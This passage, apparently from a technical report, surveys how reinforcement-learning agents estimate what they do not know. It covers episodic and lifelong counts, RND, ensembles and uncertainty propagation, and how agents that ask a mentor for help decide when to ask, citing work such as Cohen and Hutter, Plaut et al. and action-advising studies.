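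The model is much simpler than a neural network. It has one unknown quantity, and the agent makes perfect use of every observation and forgets nothing. Real agents do worse, so these numbers are a best case for how well each count measures what an agent does not know.

### What the program treats as the same state

So far, the lifelong count has covered chests in all dungeons, or positions in all mazes. A program could instead include the map in what it counts. Ghosh and colleagues write the state this way, as a pair of the context and everything that varies within the episode. If no map recurs, earlier episodes add nothing to the exact count for such a pair, so N equals n throughout the episode.

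Suppose an agent passes through the entrance hall of a simulated house once per episode. The table shows both counts when it first reaches the hall in episode 1,001, depending on what the program counts and how many houses there are.

| What the program counts | Houses | n | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 20, chosen at random | 0 | 1,000 |
| Position and house | 20, chosen at random | 0 | about 50 |
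| Position and house | A new one every time | 0 | 0 |

The agent can use its roughly 50 earlier visits to this hall to predict where the hall leads. The episodic count leaves those visits out, and the lifelong count of positions adds about 950 visits to the halls of other houses. The lifelong count of positions and houses includes only the visits to this hall. When every house is new, it equals n.

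The choice between episodic and lifelong counts therefore depends partly on which states are treated as the same. In the MultiRoom experiments of Henaff and colleagues, for instance, the lifelong count treated the same coordinates on different maps as one state. The episodic count avoids this mistake without any method for telling maps apart, because it resets every episode and a new episode usually brings a new map.

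But if the map is included and every house is new, N is 0 when the agent first enters each hall, as it would be for an untrained agent. N therefore doesn't reflect what the agent has learned about halls in general. In the dungeon model, this amounts to assuming τ² is very large. A program could avoid the problem by keeping separate lifelong counts, such as one for this hall in this house and another for halls of this kind. Someone would still have to decide which properties carry over from house to house, or train a network to find out.

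*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses the agent's belief in place of the map. Its method, HyperX, applies RND to the state and the belief together, so being in the same room counts as a different situation when the agent's belief about the task is different.

They tested this in a row of three rooms with three hidden goals, worth 1, 10 and 100 points. The first and third goals are in the middle room and the second is in an outer room. Each goal becomes available only after the agent reaches the previous one, and the agent sees only its own position. With a lifelong bonus on positions, the agent learned to reach the second goal and stayed there. By then the middle room offered little novelty, because the agent had explored it while looking for the first goal. With HyperX, finding the second goal changed the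 agent's belief, which made the middle room novel again, and the agent went back and found the third goal.

In another test, a simulated runner had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards, and got no reward until it was some distance from its starting point. Zintgraf and colleagues supplied the correct belief at every step so that errors in the belief would not affect the comparison. The average score was 639 with a lifelong bonus on the state and 824 with one on the state and belief together. When the agent had to learn its beliefs, it scored only 462 with the joint bonus alone. Early in training the beliefs were meaningless, so the agent stopped exploring too soon. Adding a second bonus for places where the belief made poor predictions raised the score to about 820.

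These scores show that the joint measure helps exploration, but not that it measures ignorance of the current task, and there is reason to doubt that it does. At the start of every episode, the agent is at its starting point and has no information about which task it faces. This is when it knows least about the task, yet the situation counts as thoroughly familiar under the joint measure because the agent has been in it in every earlier episode. The agent's uncertainty is in its belief, and a high lifelong count of states and beliefs means that the agent has had plenty of practice at acting with that degree of uncertainty.

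### Ignorance of the context and of what carries over

The dungeon model can separate these two kinds of ignorance. Hong and colleagues prove that the remaining variance is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if the agent knew the shared mean μ exactly, and the second comes from not knowing μ. The table compares the agent's second dungeon with its 101st for τ² = 1. In both cases, the agent has opened four chests in the current dungeon and, as before, ten in each earlier one.

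| Dungeon | n | Part due to this dungeon | Part due to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4 | 0.200 | 0.0234 |
| 101st | 4 | 0.200 | 0.0004 |

The first part depends on n and is the same in both rows. The second part shrinks by a factor of more than 50 as the agent gains experience of other dungeons, while n stays at 4. A long stay in one dungeon cannot replace that experience. When the agent arrives in the 101st dungeon, the variance of the estimate of μ is 0.011, and even an unlimited number of chests there would reduce it by only about 1%.

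What the agent learns about μ also stays useful, whereas each new dungeon brings a new average to learn. Hong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the total reward an agent loses while it learns. The part of this limit for learning the individual tasks grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the part for learning the shared mean grows with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore makes the first part about four times as large and the second about twice as large. In a simulation with ten tasks, their agent lost less reward than one that ignored what the tasks had in common.

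So even in a world where n matters a great deal, it measures the agent's ignorance of the current context, not of what carries over between contexts. Suppose the agent enters its 101st dungeon and finds a chest and a lever, a kind of object it never met in training. Both have an n of 0. The agent's uncertainty about the chest has a variance of 1.01, almost all of it from differences between dungeons, which the agent has met a hundred times before. The agent has no data about levers, so in the model its uncertainty about the lever has no upper limit. The lifelong count, taken over all dungeons, is 1,000 for chests and 0 for levers.

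## When does a lifelong count misstate what the agent knows?

An agent with a lifelong count of 1,000 for chests has met many chests, but it may have learned nothing from them, or what it learned may no longer hold.

### Visits that teach nothing

Many agents store their steps in a replay buffer and learn from them later, when the program draws stored steps at random and adjusts the weights to fit them. The count rises as soon as the agent takes a step, but that step can't affect the policy until the program draws it.

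Suppose the buffer holds the latest million steps and the program draws eight stored steps for each new one. On average, a step is first drawn about 125,000 steps after it is stored. Only about 0.03% of steps leave the buffer without ever being drawn, so the agent learns from nearly every step, but after a delay. With one draw per new step, the agent would never learn from about 37% of its steps.

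The uncertainty estimate that Schmitt and colleagues compared with visit counts has a similar weakness. When an episode ends, their program adds the episode's length to the total number of steps, but each learning step uses only one stored transition. The ranges around the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of that total, so they would all halve if the agent acted for four times as long without learning.

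One remedy is to raise the count when the program trains on a step instead of when the agent takes it. An RND error already changes with training instead of with visits, but it reflects the training of RND's own predictor, not of the policy.

Training may also stop having much effect, a problem known as loss of plasticity, while the lifelong count keeps rising. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a U-shaped maze without rewards. As training went on, a growing fraction of its neurons became dormant, meaning that their activity stayed below a threshold, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new parts of the maze.

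To fix this, they mixed a small share of new random weights into only the networks used to pursue novelty, at fixed intervals. Stronger mixing substantially increased the area the agent covered. They did not do this to the network that estimates the task's own reward, because random weights would have erased some of what it had learned.

### Forgetting

Ordinary training can also erase knowledge. In Stanton and Clune's imagined maze, an agent forgets how to swim while it learns to climb, but its lifelong count for the western arm would stay high.

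An RND error could rise again in this situation. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, analyse RND with infinitely wide networks, where training follows a simple equation. Let e(x) be the predictor's output for frame x minus the fixed network's output. While the predictor trains on another frame, y, the error on x changes at the rate

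de(x)/dt = −Θ(x, y) × e(y)

Here Θ measures how strongly training on one frame affects the error on another. Suppose the predictor has learned frame x perfectly, so e(x) = 0, and now trains only on a new frame y, with e(y) = 1. If Θ(y, y) = 1 and Θ(x, y) = 0.5, then e(y) falls to 0 while e(x) moves to −0.5, which raises the squared error on x from 0 to 0.25. If the program had kept training on both frames, both errors would have gone to zero.

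This rise reflects forgetting in the predictor, so the error could rise for a place the policy still handles well, or stay low after the policy has lost a skill. A more direct check is to keep some old experience and regularly test the agent's current predictions on it. Replaying that experience would also help prevent the forgetting.

### When the world changes

A lifelong count can overstate what an agent knows if the environment has changed since the agent's earlier visits, even if the agent remembers them all. Two simple adjustments give old visits less weight. A discounted count is multiplied by a number below 1, such as 0.99, after every episode. A windowed count includes only recent episodes. For example, Agent57 counts how often it has picked each policy in the last 160 episodes.

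Suppose the agent passes the building's doorway once per episode for 1,000 episodes and then stays away for 500.

| Count at the doorway | On arrival in episode 1,001 | After 500 episodes away |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Discounted by 0.99 per episode | 99 | 0.65 |
| Last 160 episodes | 160 | 0 |

The adjusted counts make sense if the building changes gradually. For example, suppose the average reward behind the doorway drifts at random with a variance of 0.01 per episode. If an agent once knew that average exactly, its estimate has an error variance of 5 after 500 episodes away, regardless of its plain count. If nothing in the building changes, both adjustments discard evidence that is still valid.

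They also fail when the change is sudden. If someone replaces the lock just before episode 1,001, all three counts are still high when the agent arrives. The agent can detect the change only by trying the door and comparing what happened with what it expected.

### Actions not taken

An agent may have stood at a fork 1,000 times and gone left every time. The fork's lifelong count is 1,000, yet the agent has no experience of going right. Counting state-action pairs, as Strehl and Littman do, solves this by giving going left a count of 1,000 and going right a count of 0.

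A pair's count still covers only one step. Suppose the left branch is a corridor that ends at a door the agent has never opened. The agent has walked down the corridor many times, so it knows that the corridor leads to the door, but it doesn't know how much reward it could get by going that way.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, carry uncertainty back from later steps to earlier ones. They start with the local uncertainty ν, which comes from a lack of data about a single action's reward and next state. Under standard assumptions, ν is at most a constant divided by N(s, a), the lifelong count of action a in state s. The total uncertainty u about the action's long-term value is then

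u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + average of u(s′, a′)

The average is over the next states s′ that the agent expects and the actions a′ that its policy would take there. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the average value of what follows.

In a hypothetical version of the corridor, let ν be 1/(N + 1). The agent has walked down the corridor 999 times and turned back at the end each time, so ν is 0.001 for both walking down and turning back. The untried door has ν = 1. The episode ends whether the agent turns back or goes through the door.

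- If the policy always turns back, u for entering the corridor is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.
- If the policy opens the door half the time, u is 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.5.

The count for entering the corridor is 999 whether or not the agent might open the door, but the uncertainty is about 250 times greater if it might.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never less than the true variance of the action's value, given the agent's data and initial beliefs. They assume that rewards are bounded, the policy is fixed and the agent can't revisit a state within an episode. Under the last assumption, the episodic count is always 0 when the agent reaches a state, so only lifelong counts can provide the local uncertainties.

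The uncertainty equation adds variances, whereas an agent with a count bonus adds terms like 1/√N, which behave like standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues show the difference with a choice between one reward of variance σ² and a chain of H rewards with variance σ²/H each. After N tries of each option, both estimates have variance σ²/N, but the bonuses are σ/√N for the single reward and H × σ/√(HN) = σ√(H/N) for the chain. With H = 10, the chain's bonus is about 3.2 times too large, and the agent has to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the bonuses are equal. In a simulation where the single reward was better, the agent with the bonus took much longer to discover this than one that used the uncertainty equation.

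They also tested the method on 57 Atari games, where the assumptions of the proof don't hold. They calculated local uncertainty with an elliptical formula like E3B's, but with a separate matrix for each action and no reset between episodes. The median score was 95% of the human level when uncertainty moved back one step at a time and 126% when it moved back up to 150 steps. An agent that received the square root of the local uncertainty as a bonus reached 77%, and one that used neither method reached 79%. The 150-step version had the lowest mean score, but a single game with very high scores strongly affects the means. The extra calculation slowed the program by only about 10%.

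*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) does something similar in programs like AlphaZero, which choose a move by searching a tree of possible futures. Each time the search reaches a new state, the program adds up the uncertainty of the rewards along the path and of the estimated value at its end, then passes the total back to every earlier choice. It estimates these uncertainties from counts or RND. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so it can predict the next state perfectly, but its value estimates are still uncertain where its network has had little training.

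In Deep Sea, searching with uncertainty clearly reduced the steps the agent needed. Without this search, an agent that learned its uncertainties from the equation above and also had to learn the rules solved a 40-by-40 grid in only two of five runs and never solved a 50-by-50 grid. In a second test, the agent wrote short programs in a language with a single instruction. It succeeded much earlier when it counted only a program's inputs and outputs than when it counted the program's complete state. Passing uncertainty back therefore doesn't remove the need to decide which states to treat as the same.

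### What an RND error measures

Theory relates an RND error to Bayesian uncertainty, though the error can look like a pseudo-count because it tends to fall with experience. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) proved that uncertainty estimates from networks trained to copy random ones never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner, and that the estimates converge to zero as data accumulate.

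Suppose many networks start from different random weights and learn the same task from the same data. Their predictions usually agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that half the expected RND error equals the variance of these predictions if all the networks are infinitely wide, have the same design and have finished training.

An RND predictor with K outputs then behaves like an ensemble of K + 1 separate networks. Its readings have a relative standard deviation of √(2/K) around the true variance. That is 45% for 10 outputs and 6% for 512, so a predictor with few outputs gives very noisy readings.

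The result also shows how an RND error differs from a count. Once training has finished, the error is zero on every training frame, whether the agent met it once or a thousand times. One example is enough because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same frame. The reward in a state may be random, and then one visit isn't enough to learn its average. If the agent's initial uncertainty about the average reward and the noise in each reward both have variance 1, the variance remaining after N visits is 1/(1 + N), which is 0.5 after one visit and about 0.001 after a thousand.

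In practice the predictor never quite finishes training, so its error still depends on the number of examples, as in Burda and colleagues' test with handwritten digits. Random details in the observations can also keep the error high in a familiar place, as in the maze with flashing walls.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues tested the relation between RND errors and ensemble variances on small networks, using 10 training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between the two shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and the trend was already visible at practical widths. They leave open what happens when networks of ordinary size learn features from the data, as the networks in game-playing agents do. Their theory also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas an agent keeps collecting data.

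### Disagreement between networks

An agent can also train an ensemble of networks to estimate the values of its actions and measure how much their estimates disagree. This disagreement reflects all of training, as a lifelong count does, but it changes only when the networks learn, and it concerns the values that the agent uses to make decisions. It can rise again if the networks forget a place in different ways.

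*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates this disagreement between networks from randomness in the world. Each network predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of one average. The variance between the networks' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the variance of their averaged distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty. If a slot machine pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, well-trained networks all predict that distribution, so their disagreement is close to zero even though the payout has a variance of 25.

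Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, tested several uncertainty measures in a task where the agent has to recognise what it can't do. The agent learned from recorded attempts to open doors of a given colour in a grid. The recorded policy was competent when the door was on the south or west wall, but followed a random network when it was on the north or east wall. In each test episode, the agent was given six colours, rejected the four with the highest uncertainty and attempted one of the other two. The table shows the average reward on the largest grids, where each correct door was worth 1.

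| Basis for rejecting tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.39 |
| RND | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 networks | 6.53 |
| UVU, a single network | 6.72 |

Most combinations of grid and colour appear somewhere in the recordings, including ones the recorded policy handled badly, so a measure of familiarity can't identify the tasks to reject. This explains why RND had no advantage over random choice, but not why it did worse. Adding a prior, which changes the uncertainty the agent starts with, more than doubled RND's score, so the result depends heavily on the measure's design.

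The 2025 paper's method, UVU, changes what RND's predictor learns. It treats the outputs of the fixed random network g as action values, computes the rewards that would make those values correct, and trains the predictor to recover the values from the rewards. The predictor can do so only if the data cover what the policy would do later.

For example, suppose the recorded agent always took action *a* in a chain of states, but the policy under evaluation takes an untried action *b* in the third state. If the error for *b* is 1 and the discount factor is 0.7, then after training the error for *a* is 0.7 in the second state and 0.49 in the first, even if the recorded agent took *a* thousands of times in each.

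The main drawback of ensembles is that they need more memory and computation, because every network has its own weights to store and train. UVU matched the performance of a 35-network ensemble with one network. Schmitt and colleagues' estimate adds only one gradient calculation, which determines how to adjust the weights.

Ensembles can also agree where they have no data. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained ten networks on clusters of points along a curve, the networks' uncertainty dropped sharply in the gaps between clusters. Uncertainty in the gaps stayed high when they added fixed random functions whose variability they could control directly.

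They then compared uncertainty estimates with an agent's actual errors, which exploration scores don't measure. They recorded data from a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart, trained networks to estimate its values, and checked whether uncertainty was high in rarely visited states and whether it rose with the error in the estimated value. Standard training did worse on both tests than a version that learned rewards and uncertainty separately. In standard training, the added random functions acted like noise in the rewards. Disagreement between the networks is therefore a more direct measure of ignorance than a count, but only if training preserves that disagreement.

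### After training ends

A deployed agent may stop updating both its weights and its lifelong counters. Suppose it then finds a cupboard that was never in its training and opens it 50 times. The count stays at 0, which is correct as a measure of what is in the weights, because the weights have learned nothing from the cupboard. If the counter kept running, it would reach 50 even though the policy hadn't changed. The counter should keep running if the weights keep learning in deployment.

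A frozen table of exact counts gives 0 for every state that was not in training, so a familiar kitchen with one cup moved gets the same count as a kitchen on fire. A frozen pseudo-count or RND predictor can score the two differently, but the scores depend on which differences affect the network's output. If the network generalises too broadly, the kitchen on fire may score as familiar. No frozen measure can detect that the world has changed since training unless the change is visible in the observation.

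An agent like VariBAD can still learn about its current task when its weights are frozen. When it first opens the cupboard, the episodic count n goes from 0 to 1, but a frozen lifelong count N stays at 0.

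## What have agents that ask for help used to decide when to ask?

A designer who uses a measure of ignorance to decide when an agent asks for help has to choose the value at which it stops and asks. The simplest choice is a fixed number of tries. In Strehl and Littman's proof, a state-action pair counts as "known" after enough tries, and R-max, an earlier exploration algorithm, uses the same kind of threshold. R-max assumes that any pair below the threshold gives the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks it out.

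Li, Littman and Walsh used the threshold differently in their 2008 "knows what it knows" framework. The learner must either make a prediction accurate to within a set margin or answer "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. Suppose it has to predict how often a biased coin lands heads, to within 0.1. The confidence interval in the first section, with a 5% chance of error, requires 185 flips for this. The learner therefore answers "I don't know" 185 times and then starts to predict. A margin of 0.05 would require 738 flips. If the program reset the count after every 100 flips of the same coin, the learner would never make a prediction.

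### A posterior over the whole history

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaced the count with a probability distribution over world-models. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's full history, which the agent never discards. The agent starts with a large set of these models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities after every step. It also decides at each step whether to defer.

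1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy that earns the most in the worst of these worlds. Call that worst-case value Y, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It draws one world-model at random, according to the current probabilities, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It then calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
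4. It draws a random positive number Z and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers if Y is zero.

Cohen and Hutter suggest, as one option, drawing Z uniformly from the range between 0 and 2. The probability that the agent defers is then half the amount by which X exceeds Y. If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.3, the probability is 30%. If later experience brings the values to 0.62 and 0.60, it falls to 1%.

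Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of deferring falls to zero over time and that the agent's own policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's. They have no bound on how long this takes, and they know of none for agents in environments this general. No one could run the agent in a realistic environment either, because updating the probabilities takes too much computation unless the set of models is very simple.

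Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, which in this report's terms have a lifelong count of zero. Suppose nobody has ever opened the cupboard. A second world-model makes the same predictions as the true one until someone opens the cupboard, and predicts zero reward forever after. If β is close enough to 1, this second model stays among the top models, so opening the cupboard has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor. If the mentor opens the cupboard and the rewards continue, the agent can rule out the second model.

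The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is 0.001 and the designer accepts a 1% risk, β must be at least 0.99999. With the same w and a β of 0.95, the bound is 50, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The designer doesn't have to foresee or describe the event, but a program must be able to recognise it without too much computation, or the set of models won't include its twin.

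Because a world-model can depend on the whole history, the set could include models of worlds where the map changes every day. In principle, the agent could then distinguish ignorance of today's map from ignorance of maps in general, which it can't do with n or N alone.

Cohen and Hutter mention a much simpler rule for a weak agent in a simple environment. The agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. This rule depends on how often the mentor has demonstrated an action in that state, regardless of the agent's own visits. It fails if states rarely repeat or if the environment has changed since the demonstration.

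### The distance to an earlier answer

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) handles states that never repeat by measuring distances. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance is the product of the chances at every step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from what a mentor does when asked.

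Plaut and colleagues' central assumption, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. Using the mentor's action from a state at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant. In their 2025 paper, they give the example of an X-ray, on which spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would have to place the two spots far apart.

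The agent has a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and a memory that starts empty. At each step it does the following.

1. It proposes an action, chosen at random according to the weights of the candidates.
2. It searches the memory for states where the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is above a threshold, or there is no such state, the agent asks. It then follows the mentor and stores the state with the mentor's action.
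4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at randomly chosen steps, even when the state is familiar, and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor. It stores these answers only if the state was also unfamiliar.

The trigger therefore depends on the proposed action as well as the distance to states where the agent asked before. Suppose the states are positions along a corridor from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.01, and the mentor went left when the agent asked at 0.300. If the agent reaches 0.305 and proposes to go left, it goes ahead without asking. If it proposes to go right and the mentor has never gone right nearby, it asks, even though it already asked only 0.005 away. Strehl and Littman's count also distinguishes between actions in the same state.

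The number of times the agent has visited a state doesn't affect when it asks for help. A state enters the memory only if the agent asked there because the state was unfamiliar. Asking again in the same state would reveal nothing new, because the mentor in this model follows a fixed policy with one action for each state. If the mentor sometimes made mistakes, the agent would have a reason to ask again. The mentor may choose a different action in a nearby state, so an answer there can still be new and affect when the agent asks later.

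Never Give Up also searches for nearest neighbours, but it empties its memory after every episode, while this agent's memory only grows. How a program judges similarity is therefore a separate choice from how long it remembers. Someone who ran this agent through many episodes would have to decide whether old answers still applied. As with lifelong counts, that depends on whether a state includes the map. If the state includes only the agent's position, an answer from another maze could stop the agent from asking for help when it should.

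### How much asking the proofs require

Plaut and colleagues begin by showing that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, even when its mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the range of inputs, from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

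For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, the wrong action in the middle of a section has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The risk falls to zero at the edges, so it averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked only 100 times has to guess in at least 99% of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Over a million steps, it makes about 500,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

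The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Answers in some places then help predict the mentor's choices elsewhere. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The distance test limits how bad each mistake can be, because the mentor took the same action somewhere nearby. With L = 1 and a threshold of 0.01, a mistake raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.01 compared with the mentor's action. If the designer lowers the threshold for longer runs, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero as runs get longer.

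The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that the same kind of agent also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask in every one.

However, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls slowly as runs get longer, particularly if a state has many dimensions (the numbers that describe it). For a run of T steps with D-dimensional states, the 2025 paper sets the distance threshold to T^(−1/(D+1)) and the share of random questions to T^(−1/(2D+2)). The next table shows values for both.

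| Dimensions | Steps | Distance threshold | Share of steps with a random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 million | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.43 | 66% |
| 10 | 100 million | 0.19 | 43% |

With ten dimensions, which is very few for a camera image, the agent would still ask at random on 43% of its steps in a run of 100 million. The limit on questions from the distance test grows more slowly, roughly as T^(D/(D+1)). With one dimension and 10,000 steps, that limit is on the order of 100 questions, compared with 1,000 random ones. Most of the questions these proofs require are therefore asked regardless of whether a state is new.

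Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to know the distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector. It also learns only from the mentor's answers, so they expect that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce how often it asks. Neither paper tests the agent in an experiment.

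### Students that track their own visits

Most experiments on agents that ask for help come from action advising, where a learning agent (the student) can ask a more competent agent (the teacher) which action to take. The student usually has a budget, which limits how many questions it can ask over the whole of training. The purpose is normally to speed up learning rather than to improve safety.

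*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes how earlier student agents decided when to ask. In 2017, Da Silva, Glatt and Costa had cooperating agents judge their own expertise by counting their visits to each state. An agent was more likely to ask in states it had seldom visited, and could act as a teacher in states it knew well. Ilhan and colleagues later replaced the count with an RND error so the method would work in environments with too many states to list. In 2020, Da Silva and others gave the student's network several heads (separate output layers that each estimate the values of actions) and had the student ask when the heads disagreed.

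These measures all fall as training goes on, whether or not a teacher has helped. Ilhan and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the teacher arrives late. By then the student may have settled on a poor policy, but it no longer asks for help in its usual states because it has visited them so often.

The test took place in a 9-by-9 grid. The student had 50 steps to get from a fixed start to a goal in another room without stepping into a pit, and one action in ten was replaced by a random one. Training lasted 100,000 steps. The teacher was available from the start in one version and from step 25,000 in the other. Each student's chance of asking was its novelty or uncertainty reading divided by a threshold, capped at 1.

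Students that asked for help based on novelty or uncertainty learned reasonably well when they had a budget of 5,000 questions and a teacher from the start. Neither kind learned from a teacher that came late. The novelty reading was low because the student had already seen the states, even though it had not learned how to reach the goal from them.

### Counting advice instead of visits

Ilhan and colleagues trained the RND predictor only on states where the student had received advice. The error therefore stays high in a state where the student has never been advised, even if it has visited that state a thousand times. With a threshold of 0.001, an error of 0.0004 gives a 40% chance of asking. Each piece of advice lowers the error, which lowers the chance of asking again.

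This amounts to a third kind of count, the number of times the agent has received advice in a state. With exact counts, it cannot exceed N, because the agent has to be in a state to receive advice there. The table compares all three counts at the start of a visit in episode 1,001, for an agent that passes the doorway once per episode.

| Situation in episode 1,001 | n | N | Advice count |
|---|---|---|---|
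| Doorway, where a mentor advised the agent in the first 20 episodes | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Doorway, if the agent has never had a mentor | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cupboard that the agent has never met | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the advice count separates the first two rows. An agent that asks for help when the advice count is zero would ask at the cupboard, as it would if it used N. It would also ask at the doorway if nobody had ever advised it there.

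In the late-teacher test, the student with the advice-based trigger did learn from the teacher, with a budget of either 5,000 or 50,000 questions. The trigger's reading was still high when the teacher arrived because the student had not yet received any advice.

The advice count in this method also fades. The program trains the predictor on each advised state only right after the advice, so its error on earlier states can rise again. In the grid, the number of questions occasionally peaked, which Ilhan and colleagues attribute to this effect. They see it as an advantage, because the student may not have absorbed a piece of advice the first time.

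A second aim was to avoid the delay caused by a replay buffer. If the novelty measure trains on the same stored steps as the student, it may not yet reflect advice the student has just received. Updating the predictor as soon as the advice arrives removes this delay, although the experiments don't show how much harm the delay did.

The advantage was smaller when the teacher was present throughout. Ilhan and colleagues compared the triggers in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 1.5 million training steps and a budget of 50,000 questions. The table shows average final scores relative to a student that asked at every step until its budget ran out.

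| When the student asks | Final score |
|---|---|
| Never | −35.0% |
| At random, on about half of its steps | +5.6% |
| When its value estimates are uncertain | +9.7% |
| When the state is new to it | +17.0% |
| When it has had little advice in such states | +20.3% |

The gap between the last two rows isn't strong evidence, because the two triggers didn't differ significantly in any single game. The thresholds were also tuned separately for each game. With a budget of 250,000, asking at random came second overall, ahead of both state novelty and uncertainty. Ilhan and colleagues suggest spreading the questions out helped because the student had more chances to act on its own policy. In the grid, a student that asked at every step did badly with the larger budget of 50,000, for the same reason.

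These scores measure how well the student learned, so they don't show whether it asked when it would otherwise have made a mistake. An advice count may well be a poor predictor of those mistakes. A student that has learned what to do in a state without advice still has a count of zero there, so it will ask anyway. The count may also be high in a state where the student has misunderstood the advice, and then it won't ask even though it needs help.

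The theoretical proposals also depend partly on advice. Plaut and colleagues' agent stores only the states where it asked for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent updates its world-models at every step, but learns about the mentor only from steps where the mentor acted.

### Novelty of whole transitions

An RND error computed for a state alone does not reflect which action the agent took there or what happened next. Castagna and Dusparic (2023), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply RND to whole transitions (the state, action, reward and next state). They are concerned about tasks with rare rewards, where an agent might often get close to a goal without reaching it. The state near the goal would then be familiar, but the successful last step would still be new.

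Their method also works without an expert. Several agents learn the same task at once, and after a fixed number of episodes the program picks one as the source, either the agent with the lowest average uncertainty over its recent transitions or the one with the best recent scores. The others then learn from a batch of the source's transitions. One way to choose the batch is to rank transitions by the receiving agent's uncertainty minus the source's. If the receiving agent's uncertainty is 0.5 for two transitions, and the source's is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, the differences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the first ranks higher.

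Agents here share experience on a set schedule, and novelty determines only what an agent receives. In the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole, for instance, five agents shared experience every 200 episodes, starting after episode 600. The RND predictor learns from all of training, but the source agent can offer only its latest 10,000 transitions, which may come from as few as 25 episodes because an episode lasts at most 400 steps.

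The measure would need changes before it could trigger caution. The reward and the next state are known only after the agent has acted, so the program would have to use the previous transition or predict the next one. Castagna and Dusparic used the measure in a method where agents ask one another for advice. An agent receives advice only if it is the most uncertain member of the team, and a majority vote decides the action. This trigger is relative, like the lifelong factor in Never Give Up. If every agent is very uncertain, only one gets help, and it comes from agents that are nearly as uncertain.

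Castagna and Dusparic report that sharing experience performed about as well overall as asking for advice, without an expert or a threshold to tune. Castagna's doctoral thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds a simulated ride-sharing service to the original three tasks. It reports that sharing matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with, with modest gains in simple environments and larger ones in complex environments. Since the whole sharing method changed along with the novelty measure, these comparisons don't show how much the measure contributed.

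### No trigger that resets every episode

No published agent appears to decide when to ask from a memory that resets at the start of each episode. The theoretical agents have no episodes. In action advising, such a trigger could use much of a limited budget on repeated questions. The student in Ilhan and colleagues' grid begins every episode on the same square, and its 100,000 steps make up at least 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps each. A trigger that fired at n = 0 would ask about the starting square at least 2,000 times, using 40% of the smaller budget to get the same answer each time. The grid's layout never changes, though, so the experiment can't show how such a trigger would do if each episode had a new map.

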